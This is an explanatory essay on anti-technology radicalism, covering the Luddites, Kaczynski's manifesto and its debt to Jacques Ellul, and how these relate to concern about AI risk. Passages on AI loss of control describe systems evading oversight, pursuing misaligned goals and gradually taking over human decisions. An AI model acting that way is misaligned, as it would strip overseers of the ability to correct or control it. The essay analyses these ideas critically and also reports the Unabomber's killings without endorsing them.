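# Anti-technology radicalism and concern about AI risk

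## What is anti-technology radicalism, and how does it differ from worry about AI?

Anti-technology radicalism is the view that modern technology forms a single system that can't be reformed, so people must dismantle all of it. Its best-known advocate was Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs. Concern about AI risk is the narrower view that one technology, advanced artificial intelligence, could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone who holds it may be content with vaccines, power stations and most software. Still, people who hold either view worry about a future in which machines make the important decisions, and both groups are sometimes called "Luddites".

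### Who the Luddites were

The original Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who, between 1811 and 1816, broke into workshops and mills and wrecked certain machines in the name of a fictional General Ned Ludd. Many of them operated machines for a living, although "Luddite" now commonly means someone who dislikes new machines or cannot work them. One of their most common targets was the stocking frame, a knitting machine that had been invented more than two hundred years earlier, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, so they cannot have been objecting to it because it was new.

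Kevin Binfield (2004), who edited the *Writings of the Luddites*, traces the Luddite unrest to pay and quality. The workers' complaints were all about their employers. In Nottinghamshire, framework knitters objected to employers using extra-wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into stockings instead of having each stocking knitted in one piece. The knitters also objected to the hiring of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears, faced a shearing frame that needed less skill and gave a poorer finish. In Lancashire, mill owners used steam looms to push down weavers' wages while food prices rose.

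Binfield goes further and argues that wartime trade restrictions, which had closed foreign markets, and scarce, expensive food threatened the workers more than machines did. On this account, workers attacked the frames because they were the nearest target. Binfield's evidence is that the movement ended when the government lifted the restrictions, food became somewhat cheaper and some employers made concessions on wages. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the government also sent in spies and soldiers, but the workers' own demands also support the argument.

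Machine-breaking was also a bargaining tool. The workshops were too scattered for a large strike, so workers wrecked frames to put pressure on owners, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". The Luddites also petitioned, protested publicly and wrote to officials, according to the National Archives in London. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents it as a lesson for today that some workers took up hammers only after negotiation had repeatedly failed. The order is less clear from Binfield's dates. A petition to Parliament failed in 1778, but the frame-breaking of March 1811 came nine months before the knitters and their employers bargained in the Nottingham newspapers, and it continued after those talks collapsed.

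People died in the Luddite conflict. In April 1812 the owner of a mill near Manchester had his men fire into a crowd, killing at least three, and soldiers killed at least five more the next day. Yorkshire Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence, and courts had many Luddites hanged or transported to Australia.

Later generations recast the Luddites as defenders of life before machines. In *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano (2025) dates a neo-Luddite revival to the 1980s. Neo-Luddism is a loose movement of people who resist particular technologies, or technological society in general, and deliberately use the old name. Binfield regards any use of the word "Luddite" outside its original period as an error.

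### Four positions

People who object to a technology want different things, and some only criticise it. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes about a hundred people in pointed gnome hats dancing through Lower Manhattan over a Fourth of July weekend, phones out of sight, chanting against AI and the big technology companies. Critics of AI need not fear human extinction, and some scorn that fear. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that industry insiders' warnings of extinction are advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds worth a huge investment. He also argued that the warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing.

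Others want governments to regulate a technology or halt it for a time. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The groups PauseAI and Stop AI hold street protests to call for a pause or a ban.

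Dismantling the technological system is a much larger aim, and people can pursue it lawfully. The Lowy Institute gives the example of Anti-Tech Revolution, formerly Anti-Tech Resistance, a movement that wants to dismantle the whole system by legal and non-violent means.

Others attack property or people. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) recounts how Vulkangruppe, a German group, sabotaged Tesla in 2024 and cut off electricity to thousands of people in Berlin in early 2026. Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, calls the ideology behind such attacks anti-technology extremism. Its adherents see technology as one "megamachine" that fuses devices and human beings, have given up on regulating it, and believe violence against it is justified. Lubrano considers them a fringe and thinks ordinary police and intelligence work is enough to contain them for now.

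Whether people want to criticise, pause or dismantle a technology is a separate question from whether they accept violence as a means, so their positions don't fit on a single scale from mild to extreme. The Luddites broke machines and killed a man, but they wanted decent wages and well-made stockings. Anti-Tech Revolution wants to end the entire system but keeps within the law. Even among people who accept violence, Lubrano found in 2025 that hatred of the megamachine did not determine how far they would go. Insurrectionary anarchists mostly attack infrastructure, research centres and companies and tend to avoid killing, while eco-extremists, who claim to fight on nature's behalf, advocate indiscriminate violence.

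The two choices may still influence each other. Lubrano thinks belief in an approaching apocalypse creates urgency and helps make violence seem legitimate. If that is right, it also matters for concern about AI risk, because people who fear extinction from AI expect a catastrophe too, or at least take the chance of one seriously.

### What people fear from AI

The central term in concern about AI risk is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use such abilities harmfully, and people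 would have to deploy them somewhere they could do damage. That tendency could come from a person's deliberate instructions, but the more common worry is misalignment, where a system has goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended.

That describes active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it. People could also lose control passively, without any AI system acting against them, if they come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer the outcome. Some writers call this gradual disempowerment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both routes in a single definition, and adds that people might also release highly independent AI systems on purpose.

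Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Singapore document, from August 2026, cites evidence that existing systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control, but its contributors did not take this as proof that such systems could cause a full loss of control. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had all raised the worry by the mid-1960s, before Kaczynski's bombings began.

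The case for a pause rests largely on the claim that regaining control of AI, once people have lost it, would be "impossible". If so, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, and the safety work has to come first. That work is unfinished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, as an open scientific problem. A company that waits alone for a solution risks losing ground to rivals, since firms expect early adoption to bring a lasting advantage and feel pressure to spend less on safeguards. Supporters of a pause therefore want a rule that binds everyone. A person can accept each of these steps without being hostile to technology, and the Future of Life Institute introduced its statement with the hope that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

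### Kaczynski's bombs and his manifesto

Kaczynski was born in Chicago in 1942 and taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, until he resigned without explanation in 1969. Two years later he moved to a cabin near Lincoln, Montana, with no electricity or running water. His first bomb exploded at a university in the Chicago area in 1978. Over the next 17 years he mailed or delivered more bombs, mainly to universities and targets connected with airlines, killing three people and injuring 23, according to CBS News' *Almanac* (2016) and most other accounts. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) gives 24 injured. The FBI's task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff but made almost no progress with the physical evidence, because Kaczynski built the devices from scrap and chose his victims through library research.

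In 1995, under the pen name "FC", he sent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* a 35,000-word essay called "Industrial Society and Its Future", which became known as the manifesto. He threatened to intensify the killings unless the newspapers printed it, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a scholarly article on his reasoning. The head of the FBI, Louis Freeh, and the attorney general, Janet Reno, approved publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author. The essay, which later writers quote, appeared in the *Post* that September.

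Thousands of people suggested names. The gamble worked because one of them, David Kaczynski, had recognised his brother's writing style and gave investigators letters and papers to compare. The FBI arrested Ted Kaczynski at the cabin on 3 April 1996 and found a live bomb there, ready to post. He pleaded guilty in January 1998, received several life sentences and died in prison in June 2023. He had published another book from prison in 2016, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, and the lawful movement that the Lowy Institute describes now has the same name.

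### The resemblance

Kaczynski drew on the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. One argument in his manifesto was that people might hand over more and more decisions to machines until they could no longer take them back. An AI researcher today would recognise this as passive loss of control. The people who signed the superintelligence statement describe a similar danger, even though they hope industrial society will survive and prosper and Kaczynski hoped it would collapse.

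Lubrano's work helps explain why outsiders confuse anti-technology radicalism with concern about AI risk. Lubrano sorts objections to technology by what people believe it threatens: their livelihoods, as with the Luddites; their ties to one another and to nature; or the survival of humanity. On this account, violent anti-technology extremism grew out of fear for humanity's survival, and much of the concern about AI risk involves the same fear by definition.

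Critics have held the resemblance between AI warnings and anti-technology radicalism against people who worry about AI. They did so after a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Within days, lawful protest groups were facing questions about the attack, Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called for the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" around AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) went further, complaining of warnings about future risks that "echo manifestos justifying present-day violence". Jordyn Abrams (2026), who researches extremism at George Washington University, made the connection to Kaczynski explicit in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric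 Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. She quoted the opening sentence of his manifesto as an example of how fear of the end times can push people into acts they would not otherwise commit.

The quotation fits that argument less well than it first appears to. Kaczynski wrote that the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "have been a disaster for the human race". He was condemning two centuries of history, and delaying a future product would not address that complaint. The alarming statements about AI that Abrams collects also come mostly from the industry's own leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk, who are not trying to bring down industrial society. If talking about catastrophe is enough to link someone with Kaczynski, then the people building AI are linked with him as well as the people protesting against them.

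Lubrano, who studies the violent fringe, drew the boundary differently in 2026, counting fear of existential risk from AI among the genuine concerns of lawful, non-violent people. Lubrano warned that treating such people as a security threat would strengthen the story extremists already tell.

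## What did Kaczynski take from Jacques Ellul?

Kaczynski took his theory of technology from Ellul, who had argued that modern technical methods form a single system, that nobody steers its growth, and that people have to adapt to it. Kaczynski took his psychological ideas mostly from popular books by scientists. The two men disagreed about what to do, since Ellul was a Christian who wrote against violence and did not want to abolish technology.

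Ellul, who died in 1994, was professor of history and contemporary sociology at the University of Bordeaux and had been a leader in the French resistance. His main book on technology appeared in French in 1954, and Kaczynski used the 1964 English translation. David Kaczynski later said it became his brother's "bible". Ted Kaczynski recalled in 1998 that the book had delighted him because Ellul was saying what Kaczynski had already been thinking.

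### Ellul's argument

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) used "technique" to mean every rationally developed method that is the most efficient available, in any field of life. Technique includes machines, but also assembly lines, filing systems, advertising campaigns and athletes' training plans. Elwell (2026), in a chapter on *The Technological System*, also includes the habit of mind behind such methods, which favours whatever people can calculate, predict and control.

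The car, which Kaczynski used as an example in paragraph 127 of the manifesto, helps illustrate the argument. In Ellul's sense of the word, the "technique" of driving includes the vehicle, the factory methods that make it cheap, the driving test, the traffic code, the insurance tables and the road planner's formulas.

Ellul thought that people stop choosing between methods once they can measure which one works best. A haulier may prefer horses, but if a rival's lorry carries more goods for less money, the haulier buys a lorry or goes out of business.

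Ellul next described what he called self-augmentation. Thousands of people make small improvements without any plan for the whole, and each improvement creates problems that other people solve with further techniques. One of his examples was the flying shuttle of 1733, which let weavers work so fast that they ran short of yarn. Inventors responded with spinning machines, which soon produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and this led to the power loom. Cars similarly brought traffic jams, and engineers responded with signals, ring roads and multi-storey car parks, which made it practical for more people to drive.

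Ellul concluded that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible. Kaczynski agreed in paragraphs 128 and 129. He wrote that people accept each advance because it looks desirable by itself, then come to depend on it, so they will give it up only for something more advanced.

The third step is the unity of technique, which Ellul called monism. He thought techniques were so interconnected that nobody could keep the good uses while discarding the rest, so he rejected the view, often expressed, that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. An ambulance, for example, needs refineries, steelworks and a road network, and it takes a whole population of drivers to pay for those, who also cause the crashes and traffic jams.

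Kaczynski took this step from Ellul almost unchanged. Paragraphs 121 to 124 of *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which he wrote as FC, describe modern technology as a unified system whose parts all depend on one another. Using medicine as his example, he argued that advanced treatment requires expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically progressive society can supply, so nobody can have much medical progress without "the whole technological system and everything that goes with it".

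Kaczynski then argued that medicine would do harm even if society could keep it and give up the rest of modern technology. If doctors cured diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to it would survive and have as many children as anyone else, so the tendency would spread. Eventually only eugenics or genetic engineering could stop it, and governments would then regulate children's genes. A code of medical ethics would make things worse, he argued, because whoever wrote it would be deciding what people's genes should be. Only a complete ban on engineering human beings would protect freedom, and he thought people would be too tempted to break such a ban for it to last.

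The weakest point in the argument, for both Ellul and Kaczynski, is the claim that people can't remove one part of modern technology and keep the rest. Medicine depends on chemistry and physics, but it doesn't follow that people can never remove a particular product or practice. Governments took the lead out of petrol, country by country until 2021, and people kept driving. Dozens of countries forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo and still practise modern medicine. Ellul could reply that engineers got rid of lead by developing other additives and new engines, so removing one technique required more technique. That reply is fair for lead but works less well for a plain prohibition. The point matters for AI because anyone who wants to stop the development of superintelligence and keep the rest of modern technology has to believe that people can remove one part.

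Ellul's fourth claim was that technique is autonomous, meaning that politics, economics and morality adjust to technical development much more than they direct it. For example, a town council may dislike cars, but if its residents already live miles from their jobs, it builds the car park anyway. In his closing chapter Ellul called it "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". Kaczynski made a similar claim in paragraph 119, where he wrote that technical necessity guides the system, whatever political ideology its leaders profess, and that people have to change their behaviour to suit the system.

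Ellul had considered some ways of regaining control over technology and thought little of them. Communists trusted history to turn technical development into freedom, and humanists such as the philosopher Henri Bergson hoped that people could master their tools with "an additional quantity of soul". Ellul dismissed both as idealism. Technicians had more practical proposals. One was to build more devices to help people cope with their technical surroundings. Ellul's most striking example was the "thinking machines" of his day. He regarded such devices as techniques of the second degree, meaning techniques for managing other techniques. Another proposal was to decide scientifically what technology was for. Ellul expected scientists who tried this to count only the human needs they could measure and to leave everything else "to the sphere of dreams".

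In the last step of his argument, Ellul wrote that technique, which was meant to stand between human beings and nature, had cut them off from surroundings to which they had been adapted for hundreds of thousands of years. Since nobody could make the new surroundings suit people, other techniques had to adapt people to them, and he discussed vocational guidance, propaganda, sport, medicine and amusement as examples. He described a man who comes home from a clean, well-organised workplace with exhausted nerves rather than the tired muscles his grandfather would have had. The man has made no real decision since adolescence, and he goes to the cinema, where for an hour or two he imagines winning the leading lady and killing the villain.

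Kaczynski made the same point about television and videos in paragraph 147, where he called mass entertainment an essential means of escape from stress and dissatisfaction. In his car example, people also end up adapting to the technology. At first nobody had to own a car, and those who bought one could go further than before. Then towns spread out until most people could no longer walk to work or to the shops. They had to accept licences, insurance and traffic rules, and even people on foot had to wait at the lights.

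Kaczynski turned part of Ellul's theory into a reason to want industrial society to collapse. If all the parts of the technological system depend on one another, a serious breakdown could bring down the whole system. In paragraphs 207 to 210 he distinguished small-scale technology, which a village can maintain without outside help, from technology that depends on large organisations. After the Roman Empire fell, he argued, village craftsmen could still make a water wheel, but nobody maintained the aqueducts. Refrigerators would also be lost, because no village could make the parts or generate the power. The technological progress that Ellul considered irreversible could therefore be reversed if the society collapsed.

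### Tracing the other sources

Critics have compared the manifesto with many books. Its complaints about meaningless work resemble those of the American critics Lewis Mumford and Paul Goodman, and its account of repressed instincts resembles Freud's. These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because so many people have complained about modern life. Sean Fleming, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, has checked the comparisons against the papers the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin.

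Fleming's first study, published online in 2021 and in the *Journal of Political Ideologies* in 2022, drew on the Labadie Collection at the University of Michigan, including footnotes that Kaczynski had left out of the published manifesto. Fleming found that Kaczynski did not read Mumford or Goodman until after he had sent the manifesto to the newspapers, and found no evidence that he had read Freud. Kaczynski's main sources were Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman.

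In the second study, *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Fleming asked whether Kaczynski was an environmentalist. Kaczynski looked like the main exception to a finding that environmental activists sabotage property but do not kill people. Fleming compared the structure of Kaczynski's thought with environmentalist ideologies, looking at which concepts were central and how they fitted together, and traced where the concepts came from. Both tests are needed because people can reach similar ideas independently and can use the same phrase to mean different things.

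Fleming used journals, drafts and unpublished essays from the cabin, letters that Kaczynski wrote from prison, and a further collection that a former FBI forensic linguist had donated to Pennsylvania Western University. Only one of Kaczynski's core concepts had an environmentalist source. He took the idea of "wild nature", meaning living things that people do not manage or control, from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. Kaczynski had already written about a version of this idea in a letter of February 1969, so he can't have added it later to attract green readers, as some critics had suspected. He did not hear of the radical group Earth First! until about 1987, nine years after his first bomb. Fleming concluded that Kaczynski's motive was opposition to technology, and that he did not fit any of the usual environmentalist categories.

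The manifesto's three signature concepts came mostly from science writers. The first is the "power process", which Kaczynski described in paragraphs 33 to 37. He argued that people need goals that take effort, and need to reach a reasonable number of them. Most people also need some autonomy, meaning that they decide for themselves how to pursue a goal. Hunter-gatherers met this need by finding food and shelter. In rich countries, in his view, survival takes little effort beyond obedience, so people look for something else to strive for.

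Kaczynski called these replacements "surrogate activities" and discussed them in paragraphs 38 to 41. They include sport, hobbies, scientific research and political activism. His test was to imagine that someone had to spend most of their time and energy on varied and interesting work to stay alive. If they would not seriously miss the goal they now pursue, the pursuit is a surrogate. The answer is hard to check, because it depends on guessing how a chemist, for example, would feel in a life they have never led. Kaczynski thought surrogates never fully satisfy people, and in paragraph 64 he blamed this for much of the purposelessness in modern life.

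The third concept, "oversocialization", describes people who have absorbed society's rules so deeply that they feel guilty about ordinary impulses such as anger. Kaczynski wrote in paragraphs 25 and 26 that trying to think, feel and act morally burdens them heavily and leaves them feeling powerless.

Kaczynski's idea of surrogate activities closely follows what Morris called "survival-substitute activities". In *The Human Zoo* (1969), Morris compared people in cities to caged animals. A zoo animal is fed and has to find some other way to occupy itself, and Morris thought that people with too little to do invent problems for the sake of solving them. He called the search for the right amount of stimulation the "stimulus struggle". Fleming's first study argued that Kaczynski built the power process by combining Morris's ideas with Seligman's work on "learned helplessness". In Seligman's experiments,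 dogs received electric shocks they could not stop. Later, when they could have escaped by jumping a barrier, many did not try. Seligman thought that people who learn that their actions make no difference may become passive and depressed in the same way.

Fleming is more cautious about oversocialization, which "appears to be borrowed" from the French biologist René Dubos.

Morris and Seligman gave Kaczynski a biological explanation for the misery that Ellul had described more than explained. Ellul had said that people were cut off from the surroundings that suited them. Kaczynski could now argue that people had evolved to struggle for survival and to see their efforts succeed, and that industrial society let them do neither. Most of his psychology therefore rests on popular science of the 1960s and 1970s, and someone could reject that psychology while accepting all of Ellul's theory of technology.

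Ellul also seems to have shaped Kaczynski's contempt for activists. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes Fleming's summary of the manifesto's main claims, including that left-wing activism is a false rebellion that distracts people from technology. Ellul had predicted that the technical society would allow its members the luxury of "useless revolt". Kaczynski opened *The System's Neatest Trick*, a later essay on the same theme, with that line.

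Some accounts say that Kaczynski and Ellul wrote to each other. Fleming's 2024 article, which draws on many of Kaczynski's letters, mentions no correspondence between them and traces Ellul's influence entirely through books. By the time he wrote the manifesto, Kaczynski had read Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution, but none of those on anarchism. The books are enough to explain what the two have in common, so the claim that they corresponded is unproven unless someone produces the letters.

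Kaczynski's remark that Ellul said what he already thought is harder to assess. Archival evidence of the books he owned or mentioned can't establish what he would have thought without them. He may well have disliked modern technology before he read *The Technological Society*. Even so, the manifesto's sequence of claims, from irreversible progress to inseparable parts to technical necessity, follows Ellul too closely to be a coincidence.

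### Ellul on violence and revolution

Fleming calls Ellul an avowed man of the left who counted Marx among his main influences. Ellul was also a Protestant lay theologian, and others often describe him as a Christian anarchist. In *Violence* (1969), he set out what he called the laws of violence. According to these laws, people who start using violence can't stop, those they attack respond in kind, and the only result is more violence. Nobody can reliably distinguish justified violence from unjustified, yet everyone who uses it tries to justify it. Ellul sympathized with oppressed people who fought back, but he did not accept that a good cause made killing right.

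Ellul and Kaczynski both thought violence was natural, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. Ellul held that violence belonged to what he called the order of necessity, the realm in which people do what circumstances compel them to do. He argued that Christians had to refuse violence because their faith called them to be free of necessity. Kaczynski wrote in a letter from prison, which Fleming quotes, that "a significant amount of violence is a natural part of human life". His ideal was life according to wild human nature, so for him the naturalness of violence counted in its favour. Fleming traces this to a harshly Darwinian picture of nature as a struggle for survival, and there is nothing like it in Ellul.

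Kaczynski's personal motives mattered too. In April 1971 he wrote in his journal that what he planned was "simply personal revenge". Prosecutors later quoted the line to argue that his ideology was a cover for hatred. But the same entry names the "scientific and bureaucratic establishment" as the target of that revenge. Fleming thinks psychology may explain why Kaczynski became violent, but only his ideas explain why he attacked scientists and executives rather than personal enemies. On that reading, Ellul's theory helped Kaczynski decide whom to blame but does not explain his decision to kill.

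Ellul and Kaczynski were closer on revolution, though they meant different things by it. In *Autopsy of Revolution*, published in French in 1969, Ellul argued that modern revolutions had mostly made the state stronger. He thought the only revolution still worth having was one against the technological society, and that it would require people to accept lower efficiency and a lower standard of living. This is close to Kaczynski's position. But Ellul recommended contemplation rather than sabotage or a seizure of power, because he thought people had to recover an inner life before they could resist anything. He wanted them to keep technology but stop treating efficiency as sacred, so that they could use technical means without becoming subordinate to them.

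### Whether the theory leaves room for hope

Ellul continued to write about technology in the 1970s and 1980s, contrary to an occasional claim that he lost interest in it in the 1970s. In *The Technological System* (Ellul 1980), first published in French in 1977, he wrote that the stage of the "technological society" had passed and that technology had become a system. He published another long book on the subject, *The Technological Bluff*, in 1988.

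In the 1977 book, Ellul also put a limit on technology's autonomy. He wrote that no technology can develop outside a particular economic, political and intellectual context, and that without the right conditions it will come to nothing. He aimed this partly at writers who promoted the machine as a perfect substitute for human thought. The limit is a large concession, because if technology depends on political and economic conditions, people who change those conditions can change what develops, and the earlier statement that nobody can check or guide it is too strong.

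Many critics have accused Ellul of fatalism. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* concedes that he can sound fatalistic, but defends him partly by noting that he wrote in the early 1950s, when people remembered the war and had begun to live with nuclear weapons. His defenders also point to the theological books he wrote as companions to his sociological ones, including one on freedom and one on hope, and to his campaigning in the 1970s against plans to develop the coast of Aquitaine for mass tourism, which suggests he did not think resistance was pointless.

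That defence shows that Ellul had hope, but not that his theory gave him grounds for it, since people can hope for things their theories rule out. His own answer, in the foreword to the American edition, is better. He said he was describing the probable course of events if people did nothing, and he named three things that could change it. A general war might destroy so much that no technological society survived. God might intervene. Or enough people might become fully aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and assert their freedom.

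On this reading, autonomy is a strong tendency that people could still resist, and Ellul wrote the book to get them to resist it. The closing chapter is much bleaker, and a reader who skipped the foreword could easily miss this qualification. Kaczynski's programme is closest to the first of the three possibilities, except that he wanted people to bring about the destruction on purpose. To get there from Ellul's premises, he also had to rule out the third. He did so by arguing that nobody can reform the system from within, but that argument depends on the claim that the system's parts are inseparable, which the removal of lead from petrol puts in doubt.

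## What did the manifesto say about machines taking over decisions?

Kaczynski argued that people could lose control of intelligent machines without choosing to, by relying on them for more and more decisions. If a small group kept control instead, everyone else would be at its mercy. He made this argument in paragraphs 171 to 178 of the manifesto to support his claim that industrial society had to end.

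Just before this passage, Kaczynski predicted a long and painful period of technical and social failures. In paragraph 171 he assumed instead that industrial society would get through those failures and run smoothly, so his argument about machines doesn't depend on anything breaking down.

### The branches of the argument

In the manifesto that The Washington Post (1995) printed, Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists had built machines that "can do all things better than human beings can do them". He wrote that machines would then do all the work, and that either they would make all their own decisions without human oversight or people would keep control of them.

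Kaczynski declined to predict what would happen if machines made all the decisions, because he thought nobody could guess how they would behave. He said only that the human race would be at their mercy. He argued that people could drift into this position without deliberately handing over power. As society's problems became more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more decisions simply because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for humans to make intelligently. The machines would then be in effective control, and people would depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

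In this account, machines could take over decisions just by being better at the work than people are, without being hostile or wanting power. Each act of delegation would make sense to the person doing it.

In paragraph 174 Kaczynski considered the possibility that people would keep control of the machines. An ordinary person might control a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. He thought an elite already did so in 1995, but the future elite would have better techniques for managing the masses and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everybody, providing wholesome hobbies and "treatment" for anyone who was dissatisfied. Even then, Kaczynski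 wrote, somebody would have to engineer people to remove or redirect their need for the power process, the pursuit of goals through effort. Such people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

In paragraph 175, Kaczynski considered what would happen if nobody succeeded in building artificial intelligence. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers. Those who kept their jobs would need ever more training and would have to be more reliable and obedient, "like cells of a giant organism". Each would work on one tiny slice of reality. He also considered a mixed scenario, in which machines did the work of practical importance and people kept busy by shining each other's shoes and waiting on each other's tables. He called this a contemptible way for the human race to end up.

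He admitted in paragraph 177 that these scenarios did not cover every possibility, but said he could think of no plausible one that was more palatable. He expected that within 40 to 100 years (2035 to 2095), people would depend more than ever on large organisations, and that engineering would shape much of their bodies and minds. In paragraph 178 he added that technology was creating an environment that humans had never adapted to. Either someone would re-engineer people to fit it, or natural selection would adapt them slowly and painfully.

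Some of the outcomes the manifesto describes are much worse than others. Almost anyone would reject extermination, but a comfortable life under a kindly elite is a disaster only for someone who accepts Kaczynski's view that people need to struggle for what they get, or who values freedom far above happiness.

### Three unstated premises

The argument that people might drift into dependence on machines takes up one paragraph, and Kaczynski left three of its premises unstated. The first is that competition rewards organisations that delegate decisions to machines. The second is that these decisions become too complex for people to oversee. The third is that there is no stable middle position in which people rely heavily on machines but could still manage without them.

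An imaginary supermarket chain can help test these premises. At first its software suggests how much milk and bread each shop should order, and human buyers approve the orders. The suggestions are good, so the buyers soon check only the unusual ones. A few years later the software places all the orders, chooses the suppliers and sets the prices. Its forecasts are so accurate that the chain closes most of its warehouses, and the experienced buyers leave. Then the suppliers install similar software, and the programs negotiate with each other. If the managers switched their software off, the shelves would be empty within days, and no one left at the chain would know how to restock them.

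Competition explains much of this. If the software reduces waste, the chain can cut its prices, and a rival that still pays hundreds of buyers loses customers. Kaczynski made a similar point in his 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*. Textile manufacturers in Massachusetts treated their workers well in the 1830s, he wrote, but in the 1840s competition led them to cut wages and lengthen hours. He also cited a 2012 article about Standard Motor Products, an American company that could survive only by replacing workers with machines whenever this was profitable.

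But governments can change what competition rewards. In 1874 Massachusetts limited factory work by women and children to ten hours a day, and every mill in the state had to obey. Regulators still require airlines to put two pilots in the cockpit, although autopilots do most of the flying. Kaczynski could reply that such rules work only where they apply. Much of the textile industry later moved to southern states with weaker limits.

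The premise about complexity confuses the ability to make decisions with the ability to judge them. Although no manager could work out a million orders a night, a manager can still see whether the shelves are full, how much food the shops throw away and what it all costs, just as a patient can judge whether an operation worked without being able to perform it. Kaczynski gave reasons to think people would lose the ability to make the decisions, but the machines would be in effective control only if people also lost the ability to tell good decisions from bad ones. That could happen if the damage took years to appear, or if the managers' only figures on waste came from the ordering software itself.

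The chain could also take a middle position and pay to remain able to survive without the software. It could keep two weeks' stock in its warehouses and have a team of buyers run one region by hand every few months. A rival that took no such precautions could charge less, so the arrangement would last only if someone made every chain pay for it, as governments make banks hold capital against losses. Paragraphs 171 to 178 don't rule this out. Kaczynski later developed a theory of why this kind of restraint always fails in the end.

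### Self-propagating systems

*Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011) is a short essay setting out the theory of self-propagating systems, which Kaczynski expanded into the second chapter of the 2016 book. A self-propagating system is any system that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing or by giving rise to new systems like itself. Examples include animals, beehives, companies, trade unions, political parties and nations. Such systems can spread without anyone intending it, as beehives do without the bees planning it.

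Kaczynski began with the principle that systems with the traits best suited to surviving and spreading tend to survive and spread better than others, which he admitted was a tautology. He then made seven propositions, which he said he could not prove. The most important is that, in the short term, natural selection favours systems that pursue their own immediate advantage "with little or no regard for long-term consequences".

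Kaczynski's main example was a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food, support more people and raise a bigger army, so it conquers neighbours that spare their trees for the sake of the future. Reckless kingdoms come to rule the region, and then the loss of the forest ruins them all. In the 2011 essay he also imagined two savings banks during a property boom. One invests heavily in property and can offer depositors higher interest, so it takes most of the cautious bank's customers. A few years later the boom ends and the reckless bank fails as well.

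Another proposition explains why the survivors become fragile. While a larger system is stable, its parts do best by taking full advantage of it, and any part that spends money preparing for a breakdown falls behind. The parts therefore come to depend on conditions staying as they are, as the supermarket chain does when it closes its warehouses.

Kaczynski thought transport and communication had limited how far any human group could extend its operations, and that old empires stopped growing when they reached that limit. Now that messages cross the world almost instantly, he expected a small number of global systems to hold most of the power and to use modern technology to compete without restraint. He borrowed the idea, from the study of industrial accidents, that catastrophic breakdowns are most likely in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a failure in one part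 spreads quickly to the others. He argued that the whole world now fits that description. In the past, a kingdom that destroyed its forests left other regions unharmed, but the collapse of a global system could be disastrous for everyone.

He thought the competitors would probably alter the climate, the atmosphere and the oceans so much that only simple organisms such as bacteria and algae survived. He offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. In the 2016 book he conceded that his forecast was unproven and his personal opinion.

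Kaczynski considered whether one system might defeat all the others, or whether the leading systems might agree to stop competing dangerously. He gave three reasons why such a peace would not last: the world would still be complex and tightly coupled, factions inside the winning system would turn on each other once they had no outside enemy, and new rivals would keep appearing, from drug cartels to legal corporations.

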